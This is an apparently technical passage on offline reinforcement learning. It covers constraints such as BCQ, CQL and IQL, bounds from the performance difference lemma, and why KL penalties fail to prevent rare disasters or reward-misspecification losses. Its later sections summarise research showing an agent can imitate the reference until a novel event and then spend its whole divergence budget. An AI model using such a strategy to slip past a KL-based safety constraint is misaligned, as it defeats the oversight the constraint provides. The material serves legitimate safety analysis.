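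Neither method evaluates states outside the log, so training applies no penalty there, and the policy's behaviour in those states depends on how its network extrapolates. The same is true of the BRAC variant that also subtracts the penalty in the Q-value, because it uses only next states that appear in the log.

### Support constraints

A second approach lets the policy choose freely among actions the demonstrator might have taken. In BCQ (batch-constrained deep Q-learning), by Fujimoto and colleagues, a generative model trained on the log proposes ten actions for the current state. A second network adjusts each by at most Φ, and the policy takes the one with the highest Q-value. BCQ is behaviour cloning when there is one proposal and no adjustment, and it becomes ordinary Q-learning, with all its errors, when proposals are unlimited and Φ is large.

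The number of proposals limits the damage a mistaken Q-value can do. If the model proposes swerving with probability 0.001, about 1% of sets of ten proposals include a swerve. The policy then swerves about that often whether the mistaken Q-value is 10 or 10,000, whereas under the KL formula the probability keeps rising with the Q-value. With a hundred proposals, the policy swerves about 9.5% of the time. *Value Flows* (2025) uses the same selection rule and treats it as an implicit KL constraint. The KL divergence is at most log N − (N − 1)/N for N proposals, or 1.4 nats for ten.

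Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, in a deterministic environment with finitely many states, a policy's values can be estimated exactly under every possible reward if and only if the policy uses only logged state-action pairs. In such an environment, one example shows what an action does in a given state. The table-based version of BCQ then does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any logged state. When outcomes are random, exact values may require unlimited data.

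In the BCQ paper's robot experiments, BCQ was the only method to match or beat the behaviour policy in every setting. It did much better than the expert that generated a log of 100,000 steps by acting randomly 30% of the time and noisily the rest. Behaviour cloning beat BCQ on pure expert data, where there was little to improve. BCQ's performance also fell as Φ, the limit on adjustments to actions, grew, which fits the explanation that larger adjustments expose the policy to worse estimates.

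BEAR (bootstrapping error accumulation reduction), introduced by Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019) in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, applies a looser condition. It maximises a conservative Q-value while keeping the maximum mean discrepancy between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's below a threshold. This measure compares two sets of samples by their similarity, and BEAR uses it to approximately match the support of the demonstrator's actions without having to match their frequencies. Zhang, So and colleagues (2026) note in *LASER* that such distances can be loose enough to allow actions outside the data, while KL can be too restrictive.

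Newer methods build the restriction into the policy. They train a decoder that turns random numbers, called latents, into the demonstrator's actions. A second policy then chooses the latent instead of the action. If the latents stay within the region used in training and the decoder is accurate, every resulting action lies within the demonstrator's support.

Keeping actions inside the data's support solves only part of the problem, because Q-values can be wrong there too. In a two-dimensional navigation task, Zhang, So and colleagues found that a latent policy settled on a false peak in the Q-values and got stuck at a wall. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over several actions, got it past the wall. With this bonus and the same settings on 40 simulated tasks, LASER outperformed the other methods they tested, including some tuned for each task.

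BCQ also gives some protection in states with little data. It trains two Q-networks and gives the lower estimate a weight of 0.75 in the target, so disagreement between them reduces the value of actions that lead to such states. But the targets only use next states from the log. In a state outside the log, the generative model has to extrapolate to propose actions, as does a latent-space decoder.

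### Pessimistic values

CQL (conservative Q-learning) changes the Q-values and leaves the policy free to maximise them. Agand and Chen describe its regulariser as one that lowers Q-values for the policy's own actions and raises them for logged actions. In its basic form, CQL minimises

½ · (error in the Q-value)² + α · ( E[Q(s, a) for a from π] − E[Q(s, a) for a from the log] )

If the learner stores values in a table, setting the derivative to zero shows that each value ends up exactly α · (π(a|s)/π_log(a|s) − 1) below its target, where π_log is the action's frequency in the log. For swerving at β = 1, the ratio is 0.89 divided by 0.001, or 890, so an α of 0.02 lowers the mistaken estimate from 10 to about −7.8. Averaged over the policy's actions, the reduction equals α times the chi-squared divergence, so CQL penalises rare actions much more heavily than a KL penalty does. A neural network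 only approximates this result, because lowering one value also changes nearby values.

In *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that such reductions can spread to good actions nearby and then, through bootstrapping, to the values of earlier states. They instead add a correction of η · (Q_behaviour − Q) to the target, where Q_behaviour is the estimated value under the behaviour policy. This correction moves an estimate of 10 down towards a behaviour value of 1, and moves an estimate that is too low up. However, Q_behaviour is itself an extrapolation for an action absent from the log.

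The theoretical case for pessimism comes from Jin, Yang and Wang (2021), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* Suppose every estimate Q̂(a) comes with a margin Γ(a), and the true value lies within Γ(a) of the estimate. The pessimistic rule picks the action with the highest lower limit, Q̂(a) − Γ(a). For a single decision, the guarantee takes three steps:

1. The true value of the chosen action is at least its lower limit.
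2. That limit is at least the lower limit of the best action, because the rule picked the highest one.
3. The lower limit of the best action is at most 2Γ below its true value, so the loss is at most 2Γ(best action).

Over many steps, the loss is at most twice the sum of the margins along the best policy's path. The log therefore has to cover good behaviour, but not every bad alternative. If the margins in the three-action example are 0.1 for braking, 0.3 for holding speed and 30 for swerving, the lower limits are 0.9, 0.7 and −20, and the rule selects braking. The loss is at most 0.6 if holding speed is really best, but it could be as high as 60 if swerving is.

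In principle, the guarantee extends to unfamiliar states, because their large margins lower the value of any route through them. In practice, neural networks don't give reliable margins. Fujimoto and colleagues trained groups of four and ten Q-networks on expert data, and a policy to choose actions on which the networks agreed. The value estimates became stable, but the policy didn't keep to the expert's actions.

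CQL's protection is also narrower than the general theory's. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, define a pessimistic value function as one that never exceeds the true value of any action in logged states, which sets no limit in other states. They find that how pessimism varies across states and actions can matter more than its size. Their simulated robot arm trains with its shoulder at four points around a circle and then has to work from any point. They prove, for idealised very wide networks, that pessimism of any size leaves the policy optimal in the new positions if it is the same across all four training positions and keeps a large enough gap between the value of the best action and the rest. Even mild pessimism can make the policy fail there if it is uneven.

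In experiments with ordinary networks, symmetric pessimism did little harm, even when it was ten times as large as the highest possible return. The networks in these experiments received their target values directly. In offline learning, where the values are reduced depends on the log, and a log that covers some positions better than others produces uneven reductions.

### Learning only from logged actions

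IQL (implicit Q-learning) avoids the unreliable term in the target by never using the value of an unlogged action. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) describes its two steps. The first fits a state value V(s) to the Q-values of logged actions, with a loss that penalises underestimates more than overestimates. The second fits Q to r + γV(s′).

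A parameter τ between 0.5 and 1 controls the asymmetry. Suppose nine in ten logged actions in a state are worth 0 and one in ten is worth 10. At τ = 0.5, V is the plain average, 1. At τ = 0.9 it is 5, and at τ = 0.99 it is about 9.2. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best logged action, and computing it doesn't require evaluating any action outside the data.

IQL then usually trains a policy by weighted imitation, giving each logged action a weight of exp(α(Q − V)) so that better actions count for more. With enough data and a flexible policy, the optimum has the same exponential formula as for the KL penalty, with α in place of 1/β. This objective gives no support to actions missing from the log, but an action that occurs once in a thousand decisions and happened to end well can still dominate the policy, as swerving did. One example with a weight of e¹⁰ counts as much as about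 3,000 examples with a weight of e².

Weighted imitation also makes poor use of good Q-values. Park and colleagues compared it with an objective close to that of TD3+BC, which trains the policy to choose actions with high Q-values while a cloning term keeps it near the logged actions. Across 15,488 training runs in eight simulated environments, the TD3+BC-like objective was better or about as good in 15 of 16 settings. With IQL values and data from exploratory policies, it scored 191 on a walking task, against 99 for weighted imitation. Weighted imitation mostly blends logged actions, so it cannot do much better than they do when most are poor.

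IQL has no special rule for unfamiliar states. The policy never trained on them, so it extrapolates from whichever logged states the network represents similarly.

### One weight for mixed data

Real logs are rarely uniform. Suppose the same β applies to two roads in a fleet's log, a motorway and a mountain road. The log covers the motorway thoroughly, but the drivers follow too closely there. They leave a longer gap only 10% of the time, although its true value is 2 higher. The log has few trips on the mountain road, where the clone gives overtaking on a bend a probability of 1% and the Q-network wrongly estimates its value as 5 higher than that of staying behind.

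| β | Leaves a longer gap on the motorway | Overtakes on the bend |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15% | 3% |
| 2 | 23% | 11% |
| 1 | 45% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 86% | 99.6% |

A strong penalty keeps the drivers' bad habit even where the data could correct it, while a weak one lets the policy move away from the data where there are too few examples to expose the error. No intermediate β avoids both problems, because any β low enough to make the longer gap the usual choice also gives overtaking a probability of at least 71%. Dong and colleagues describe the same dilemma for policy constraints in general, where tight constraints reproduce the demonstrator's faults and loose ones bring back extrapolation error.

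A separate weight for each state would help, but setting it requires knowing how much relevant data each state has. Ni, Mei and Xu (2026) point out in *CoDrift* that when states are continuous, the log contains essentially one action for each exact state. Any count of relevant data therefore depends on which states a model treats as alike, and this is hardest to judge where data are scarce. Tuning one weight per dataset gives only a compromise across states, and Zhang, So and colleagues list the need for this tuning as one drawback of distance penalties.

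### Flow and diffusion policies

Some errors near the data come from a reference policy that is too simple, such as the earlier bell curve that steered into a parked van. A penalty towards such a reference pulls the new policy the wrong way. Diffusion and flow policies can both represent two separate habits. A diffusion policy generates an action by removing noise in steps. A flow policy moves a random starting point z to an action along a learned velocity field. In training, its network receives a random point on the straight line from z to a logged action a and learns to output the direction a − z.

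The difficulty is making such a policy maximise Q-values, because the gradient has to pass back through every generation step, which is slow and unstable. *Flow Q-Learning* (2025) separates the two jobs. A flow policy learns only to imitate, and a second policy, which produces an action in one step, maximises

Q(s, π(s, z)) − α · ‖π(s, z) − π_flow(s, z)‖²

so that it stays near the flow policy's output for the same noise z. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this also makes the finished policy fast to run. As the toy spirals of Doo and colleagues showed, the one-step policy gives up some of the flow's flexibility.

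Ni, Mei and Xu build a one-step policy using three forces on each proposed action. The first pulls it towards the action logged in that state, the second pulls it towards the mix of actions logged across many states, and the third pushes it towards higher Q-values. They tested the policy on 73 simulated tasks and compared it with published results for earlier methods. The table gives average scores for some of the task groups. These are success rates in per cent, except for Adroit, a set of hand-manipulation tasks that uses a normalised score. ReBRAC is a refined version of TD3+BC with a simple policy, and FQL is Flow Q-Learning.

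| Task group | Cloning | IQL | ReBRAC | FQL | CoDrift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 11 | 53 | 81 | 79 | 84 |
| Four-legged robot, giant maze | 0 | 4 | 26 | 9 | 46 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 2 | 33 | 22 | 58 | 83 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 15 |
| Moving two cubes | 2 | 7 | 12 | 29 | 49 |
| Older maze tasks (D4RL) | 17 | 57 | 78 | 84 | 73 |
| Adroit | 48 | 53 | 59 | 52 | 50 |

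The gains are large on several hard tasks, but they do not show that a flexible policy is always better. ReBRAC beat FQL in the giant maze and led all the methods on Adroit. CoDrift's result in the giant maze varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 22 points. Other 2026 papers report similar progress on tasks selected from the same benchmark, OGBench. Doo and colleagues report an average gain of 10.6 percentage points over the best earlier methods, and *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score of 68 on six tasks, compared with 47 for FQL.

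A policy that models the logged actions more accurately does not necessarily act better in states outside the log. *One-Step Flow Q-Learning* (2025) trained policies for a simulated running robot on mediocre data, then compared their actions with an expert's in states the expert visited. The training data did not cover most of those states. The squared error was 0.458 for the flow method and 0.462 for a diffusion method, and with a more varied log it was 0.560 and 0.582. The flow method also earned higher returns, but the differences in error are too small to explain much of that gain.

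### Failures in states outside the log

Park and colleagues asked whether poor Q-values were what limited offline methods. They measured the squared distance between a policy's actions and those of a near-optimal expert in three sets of states: the training data, held-out data from the same source, and the states the policy reached when it ran. They then continued training IQL policies online in six simulated tasks.

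In many of the tasks, online practice improved accuracy only in the states the policy itself reached. Accuracy on the training and held-out states stayed flat while performance rose. This is partly expected because online practice supplies data from the policy's own states. But of the three measures, accuracy in those states also best predicted performance. Park and colleagues conclude that current methods may already learn about as good a policy as the data allow in familiar states, and that differences in performance largely reflect what happens in other states. Constraints on actions in logged states do not directly address the policy's behaviour in those other states.

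When Park and colleagues added noise to an expert's actions during data collection, the logged actions got worse, but the policies trained on them generally improved because the log covered more states. They also adjusted each action while running the trained policies, in the direction that raised its Q-value. This improved results on many tasks, though it relies on Q-values in the same unfamiliar states.

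When nobody can collect more data, a learned simulator can generate some. Agand and Chen added simulated steps to ReBRAC's training data after filtering out those that looked implausible or uncertain. The average score rose from 18.7 to 23.0 on logs of random behaviour but fell from 106.1 to 102.4 on expert logs, perhaps because the simulated steps diluted the good examples. They trained the simulator on random, mediocre and expert data together, so part of the gain on random logs may come from information those logs did not contain.

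Offline methods can still fail when the data cover the behaviour they need. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested this in a follow-up, *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*. They generated up to one billion steps for each of four difficult simulated tasks, about a thousand times the usual amount, and removed goals that might require behaviour outside the data. IQL, behaviour cloning with a flow policy, and two other standard methods still levelled off well below full success. None solved the hardest task, rearranging eight cubes, and neither did a network with 591 million parameters.

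The 2025 study attributes much of this to bootstrapping over long horizons. Its test case is a chain of up to 4,096 states in which one action moves forward and the other returns to the start. Ordinary Q-learning passes value back one step at a time, so errors can build up over thousands of updates. A version that adds up 64 logged rewards before using an estimate needs only 64 updates to cover the longest chain. Its performance fell more slowly as the chain grew, and similar changes helped on the robot tasks. Small errors in Q can therefore accumulate over a long horizon and produce a poor policy, even in states the data covers well.

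## How can a small divergence cost a large amount of reward?

Offline methods penalise divergence from the reference policy to limit the damage from wrong Q-values. But a policy can stay very close to the reference and still lose most of the reward, even when the reward is exactly what the designers want. If the Q-values were exact, the penalised optimum would earn at least as much as the reference. The reference incurs no penalty, so its score equals its return, and any policy that scores at least as well must earn at least as much. An offline learner has only estimates, so it may pick a policy that scores higher than the reference by those estimates but earns less, and the penalty only keeps that policy nearby.

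### The performance difference lemma

The performance difference lemma gives the exact gap between two policies' returns. Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, credits it to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). It uses the advantage of an action, A_ref(s, a) = Q_ref(s, a) − V_ref(s), where V_ref(s) is the expected return from state s under the reference policy. The advantage is the change in return if the car takes action a once and then follows the reference. With J for a policy's return, the lemma is

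J(π) − J(π_ref) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ Σₐ π(a|s) · A_ref(s, a) ]

where the expectation is over the states the new policy visits, with discounting. The proof hands control to the new policy one step at a time:

1. The new policy chooses the first action and the reference chooses the rest. Compared with following the reference throughout, the expected return changes by the average advantage of that first action.
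2. The new policy also chooses the second action. This adds the average advantage in the state the car has now reached, multiplied by γ.
3. Continuing in this way gives the new policy the whole trip. The total change is the discounted sum of the advantages along the new policy's own path, and the factor 1/(1 − γ) turns the average over states back into a sum.

To get a bound from this, let ε be the largest total variation between the two policies in any state, and let rewards lie between 0 and r_max. The reference's own actions have an average advantage of zero, so only the difference between the policies matters. In each state, the new policy moves at most ε of the probability from some actions to others. Q-values lie between 0 and r_max/(1 − γ), so this move changes the expected value by at most ε · r_max/(1 − γ). Putting that into the lemma gives

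|J(π) − J(π_ref)| ≤ ε · r_max / (1 − γ)²

The bound on lost return grows with the square of the horizon, because a longer horizon gives the policy more chances to go wrong and leaves more reward to lose each time. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, the highest possible return is 100. A total variation distance of only 0.01 already makes the bound 100, which allows for losing all of that return.

This bound is somewhat too pessimistic because it can count the same loss more than once after a car has crashed. We can sharpen it because two policies with total variation ε can be made to agree on each decision with probability at least 1 − ε. Their trips are identical until they first disagree. The loss is largest if all reward disappears from that point on, in which case it is ε · r_max / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε))).

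| Total variation per state | Simple bound | Largest possible loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 92 |

A policy that departs from the reference in one decision in a hundred can therefore lose half the maximum return.

### Estimating the change from the reference's states

The lemma averages over the new policy's states, but an offline learner has data from the demonstrator's states. The two sets of states are similar when the policy changes only slightly. According to *MHER* (2021), the state distributions of two policies in the same environment differ by at most tε in total variation after t steps.

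*Muesli* (2021) gives the resulting guarantee that the true gain is at least the gain calculated on the reference's states, minus 4ε²γA_max/(1 − γ)², where A_max is the largest advantage in absolute value. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the subtracted term is about 4A_max. If no single action can change the return by more than 1 point, the calculation overstates the gain by at most 4 points out of 100. If one action can lose all 100 points, the subtracted term is about 400 points, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

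Kakade and Langford worked out how far a policy can move and still be sure to improve. Their method replaces a fraction of the current policy's decisions with those of a better policy. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the replacement actions have an average advantage of a tenth of the maximum return, which is very large for a single decision. Their rule then replaces one decision in 4,000 and guarantees a gain of 0.125% of the maximum return. Practical methods take much larger steps and give up the guarantee.

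### A fatal action

Suppose one action always causes a fatal crash, which ends the trip. The reference policy takes it with probability 0.001 per step and the new policy with probability 0.01. As in the earlier example of drifting onto the shoulder, which had the same probabilities, the KL divergence at each step is

0.01 · log(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 · log(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.0230 − 0.0090 ≈ 0.014 nats

The chance of surviving 100 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, under the reference and 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, under the new policy.

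The KL divergence between two policies over a whole episode is the sum of the expected per-step divergences. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) proves this for sequences of generated text. It also holds for driving, because the probabilities of what happens on the road after an action are the same whichever policy chose it, so they cancel in the log-ratio. The new policy makes 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 63.4 decisions on average before it crashes or completes the trip. The whole-episode divergence is therefore 63.4 × 0.014, or about 0.89 nats.

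| Steps in the trip | Survival, reference | Survival, new policy | KL per step (nats) | KL per episode (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 99.0% | 90.4% | 0.014 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 36.6% | 0.014 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 0.004% | 0.014 | 1.41 |

The per-step figure is the same in every row, so the danger can't be judged from it alone. The whole-episode figure does limit the loss. If a trip earns 1 for survival and 0 otherwise, the loss cannot exceed the total variation between the two policies' distributions of trips. By Pinsker's inequality, that is at most √(0.89/2), or 0.67, and the actual loss is 0.54.

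An offline learner could easily learn such a policy. A log of 1,000 decisions by the reference has a 37% chance of containing no fatal action, in which case the learner has to extrapolate that action's Q-value. Under the exponential formula for the KL-penalised optimum, the fatal action's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 if its estimated Q-value exceeds that of the safe action by 2.3β. If survival is worth 100 points and β = 1, the total penalty over the trip is 0.89 points, while the expected loss is 54 points.

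Some methods, like one variant of BRAC, also penalise later divergence. *Divergence-Augmented Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) added the log-ratios on later steps to the penalty in PPO, a standard online algorithm, and tested the result on 58 Atari games. Scores rose on 35 games, fell on 14 and stayed about the same on 9. The comparison with plain PPO does not separate the benefit of penalising later divergence from the benefit of having this kind of penalty. Penalising later divergence would add nothing for the fatal action itself, because no decisions follow it.

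### What makes small differences dangerous

The fatal action does so much harm because the car cannot recover from a crash. If the car lost only one step's reward per crash, the new policy would lose about 0.9 points more than the reference over 100 steps. The same change in probabilities, with the same divergence per step, would then have little effect on total reward.

A long horizon can make guarantees useless even when the policy barely changes at each step. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error in predicting a language model's change in reward from text generated by a slightly different version. With 4,096 tokens (small units of text), a divergence of at most 0.0001 nats per token and a maximum reward of 1, the classical bound on this error is 1,677. The paper's own bounds reduce it to 35, or to 8.2 if the whole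 sequence's divergence is only 0.01 nats. Even 8.2 is too large to guarantee an improvement when the reward cannot exceed 1. The whole-sequence divergence is much more useful for limiting the loss itself, since at 0.01 nats the expected reward can fall by at most 0.07.

A small change in action probabilities can cause a large loss even when no action is fatal. Kakade and Langford describe a row of states with a goal at the right-hand end, where one action moves right and two move left. With 50 states, a policy that chooses uniformly among the three actions needs about 3 × 10¹⁵ steps on average to reach the goal from the far end. A policy that moves right half the time needs only 2,450. If the better policy is the reference, the uniform policy diverges from it by 0.057 nats per step. At ten decisions per second, the reference policy takes about four minutes on average to reach the goal, and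 the uniform policy takes about ten million years. Every wrong move is reversible, but the uniform policy moves left twice as often as right.

Rare disasters are a problem for any penalty based on probabilities. Raising a very small probability p to 10p produces a KL divergence of about 14p nats. If the disaster causes a loss of C, the expected loss rises by 9pC. The increase is therefore about 0.64C per nat of divergence, however rare the disaster is. A penalty strength that works for scraped bumpers can be far too weak for collisions with pedestrians, which are rarer and so less likely to appear in the log.

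The average divergence can also be small when the divergence in a single critical state is large. Li and colleagues prove that no limit on the divergence of a whole sequence can guarantee a limit on the largest divergence in any one state. Their example has a divergence of 1 nat in a state that occurs with probability p, and none elsewhere. As p shrinks, so does the total, but the divergence in that state remains 1 nat. For a car, the critical state might be a level crossing with a train approaching, which comes up once in 10,000 steps. The reference brakes there with probability 0.999 and the new policy with probability 0.5. The divergence is 2.76 nats at the crossing but averages 0.0003 nats per step. If the penalty for hitting the train is 100,000 points, the new policy loses an extra 5 points per step on average, while ordinary progress earns 1.

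### Large differences that cost nothing

A large divergence can also leave the return unchanged. At a red light, the reference policy holds the car with the foot brake 99.9% of the time and with the parking brake otherwise. A new policy that always uses the parking brake has a divergence of 6.9 nats at every red light, about 490 times the divergence per step in the fatal example. The car stays still either way, so both actions have an advantage of zero, and by the lemma the return does not change.

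A penalty strong enough to prevent a rare crash can therefore block many harmless changes, including helpful ones. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that both problems can occur in one environment, even with the correct reward. An agent earns nothing until it takes a certain exit, then earns between 0.95 and 1 on every later step. The reference takes the exit with probability 0.01 per step and, with γ = 0.9995, earns about 90% of the maximum. A policy that never takes the exit earns nothing, yet its divergence from the reference is only 0.01 nats per step.

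After the exit, one action earns 1 and the other earns 0.95, and the reference policy almost never chooses the better one. The optimal policy always chooses it, so its divergence from the reference can be arbitrarily large. A divergence limit that excludes the useless policy then excludes the optimal one too. In this example, the excluded improvement is only about 10% of the maximum return, far less than the possible loss.

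### Why no action penalty gives a general guarantee

Using a different divergence in the action penalty does not solve the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for nearly all action penalties based on an f-divergence, a family that includes KL, total variation and chi-squared. The penalty may be any strictly increasing function of the discounted average divergence that is zero when the average is zero. For any such penalty and any r between 0 and 1, there is an environment where an imperfect training reward has correlation r with the true reward under the reference policy, but some policy scores higher than the reference on the penalised objective and earns less true reward.

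The construction has four states. In two of them, the training reward equals the true reward, which is +1 in one and −1 in the other. The remaining two are a good state, with a true reward of +1 and a training reward of −1, and a bad state, with these values swapped. The agent can stay in the good state or move to the bad one, which it can never leave. No other choice affects the reward. The reference policy leaves the good state with probability 1 − γ per step, and the new policy leaves with twice that probability.

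The figures below are for r = 0.5 and a KL penalty. Divergence and reward are discounted averages per step, and one unit of reward is one standard deviation under the reference policy.

| γ | Probability of leaving, reference and new | KL (nats) | Change in training reward | Change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.00033 | +0.083 | −0.083 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 and 0.002 | 0.000032 | +0.083 | −0.083 |
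| 0.9999 | 0.0001 and 0.0002 | 0.0000032 | +0.083 | −0.083 |

Making the horizon ten times longer divides the divergence by about ten but doesn't change the loss. A long enough horizon therefore makes any penalty fixed in advance smaller than the apparent gain. The policy that maximises the penalised objective also fails, because in this example any gain in training reward is an equal loss of true reward.

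The theorem is about guarantees across all environments. In one known environment, designers using a KL penalty can make the loss as small as they like by raising β, but this also reduces the improvement. The loss in the construction is also modest, at most (1 − r)/6 standard deviations, and it vanishes as the training reward approaches the true one. That fits the earlier result that a correct reward and exact Q-values cannot produce a policy worse than the reference. But even with a correct reward, a learner whose Q-values overestimate the bad state would make the same mistake.

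### When the worst case does not apply

In a one-step problem, γ is zero and the bound is ε · r_max. The fatal action then lowers survival from 99.9% to 99%, and there are no later states in which the harm could grow.

Action and occupancy penalties coincide in one-step problems and can also agree over longer horizons. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for text generated token by token, where each state is the text so far and can therefore be reached by exactly one sequence of actions. The discounted sum of the per-token KL divergences then equals the KL divergence between occupancy measures. The equality requires the sum, because a per-token average would again remove the effect of the text's length. Few other environments have this one-to-one link between states and action sequences, because different actions often lead to the same state and outcomes are often partly random.

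Physical systems can also be safe because mistakes can be corrected. The general bound allows a single action to lose the entire return, but a correctable mistake loses much less, as in the analysis of DAgger. If the reference policy can always recover from one wrong action while losing at most c in total, the lemma limits the loss to εc/(1 − γ). The limit c has to hold for the reference policy itself, in whatever state the wrong action leads to. A clone trained only on a human driver's uneventful trips may be unable to straighten the car after a skid, even if the driver could.

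## What happens when an atypical action takes the agent where the reference policy knows nothing?

When a car skids, the penalty still compares the new policy with the clone of the driver. The clone assigns a probability to every steering angle, just as it does on a dry straight road, but the log contains no skids to support those probabilities. If the clone spreads its probability widely, the penalty is too weak to constrain the new policy much. If it puts nearly all its probability on one arbitrary angle, the penalty pulls the new policy towards that angle, though no data support it.

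### Close to the imitator, far from the demonstrator

A policy can be very close to an imitator and still do things the demonstrator would never do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show this with a single yes-or-no choice. Suppose a driver never runs a red light. The imitator runs one with probability 0.005, and the new policy copies the imitator exactly. The three divergences are then:

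- KL(new policy, imitator) = 0
- KL(driver, imitator) = log(1/0.995), or about 0.005 nats
- KL(new policy, driver) = ∞

A better imitator does not fix this. If it runs red lights with probability one in a billion, the second number is almost zero, but the third is still infinite.

Training an imitator reduces only KL(driver, imitator), because the log loss averages over actions the driver took. That divergence stays small as long as the imitator gives enough probability to the driver's actions, and it depends little on how the imitator distributes the small remainder. The new policy can exploit that remainder. If its estimated reward favours running red lights, raising the probability of doing so from 0.005 to 0.5 adds only 1.96 nats to the KL penalty.

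### Why more data doesn't close the gap

More data shrinks the remainder in familiar states, but Cohen and colleagues prove that it helps much less in new situations when the reference is an ideal Bayesian imitator. Such an imitator assigns weights to many candidate models of the demonstrator and predicts with their weighted average. After each observed action, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave to the action.

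Suppose one candidate is "drive like this driver" and another is "drive like this driver until the odometer reaches 100,000 km, then accelerate as hard as possible". If the car has never reached 100,000 km, both candidates fit the log equally well, however much driving it contains, so only their starting weights distinguish them.

The paper sets these weights by Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable model and halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its program. If the strange candidate takes 20 more bits to write down than the ordinary one, its weight is about a millionth of the ordinary one's. Once the odometer passes 100,000 km, a policy that accelerates as hard as possible incurs a total divergence of at most 20 · log 2, or 13.9 nats, over the rest of the car's life. Over 1,000 steps this limit averages 0.014 nats per step, the same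 as in the earlier example of the fatal action, and over a million steps it averages 0.000014.

The general theorem covers any event E that has just happened for the first time. Write U for the function that scores whole histories and K(x) for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. The proof takes four steps:

1. A search program can find a policy π\* whose value is as close to the optimum as desired. It needs to contain U and a number c that encodes the value to reach.
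2. For every candidate model, there is a second candidate that behaves identically until E happens and follows π\* afterwards. Its program is longer by at most Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(c) + d bits, where d is the length of the fixed code for the search and the switch.
3. The two candidates make the same predictions until E happens, so the data leave the ratio of their weights unchanged, at no less than 2^(−Δ).
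4. Adding up over all candidates, at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight is on models that now follow π\*. The imitator therefore gives every future sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π\* gives it, so KL(π\*, imitator) is at most Δ · log 2 nats.

The number of logged decisions does not appear in the limit. The history affects the limit only through c, which is the target value multiplied by the probability the model gave to the history so far. Rounding c keeps its contribution small, because ten binary digits are enough to get within 0.2% of the target, and a few dozen more bits record c's order of magnitude, even for a very long history.

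More data can help indirectly, because simple events become less likely to be new. Cohen and colleagues show that this benefit grows extremely slowly, because the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events of the form "the clock reaches step T", which are always new when they happen. Some enormous values of T, such as 10¹⁰⁰, take only a few symbols to write. The result is therefore weaker in practice than it sounds, because the simplest future event may lie far beyond the agent's lifetime. Their comparison with self-driving cars is more persuasive, since developers have enormous datasets and still encounter road conditions that are not in them.

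An agent can deliberately wait for an unprecedented event, imitating the reference policy until then, which adds no divergence. It can then use its whole divergence budget at once. This is harmful when near-optimal behaviour under the estimated reward is bad, as Cohen and colleagues assume it often is for very capable agents.

### Would a total variation limit be safer?

Cohen and colleagues prove that limiting a policy's total variation from the reference has a serious flaw, even when the reference is a perfect copy of the demonstrator. This limit might seem more cautious because total variation never exceeds one. But among the policies within the limit, the one with the highest estimated value makes an action more likely only if that action has the highest possible estimated value. If any other action had gained probability, moving a little of that gain to the best action would raise the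 policy's estimated value without increasing its distance from the reference, so the policy could not have been the best one.

For example, a driver takes route A 70% of the time, route B 30% of the time, and never takes route C, which crosses a closed bridge. The value estimate wrongly ranks C first. With a total variation limit of 0.01, the policy with the highest estimated value takes C 1% of the time. Under any finite KL limit, it never takes C, because the driver never does.

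Cohen and colleagues conclude that KL is the better regulariser, but the comparison also depends on the size of the limits. A total variation limit of 0.01 on whole trips lets the probability of any disaster rise by at most one percentage point, while a KL limit of 10 nats lets an outcome with a reference probability of 1 in 22,026 become certain. KL's advantage is greatest when the reference policy gives bad actions a probability of exactly zero, which policies learned by imitation rarely do.

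### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a language model. They used the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, trained only to predict text. Mixtral played a student, and an agent built on Mixtral played a teacher. A sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The reference policy was the unmodified Mixtral.

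A fixed penalty per nat became too small to matter when the agent found a strategy with a high reward, and a penalty large enough to stop the strategy also stopped the agent from learning anything. Cohen and colleagues therefore gave the agent a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, and the policy network set how much of the remaining budget to use on each token.

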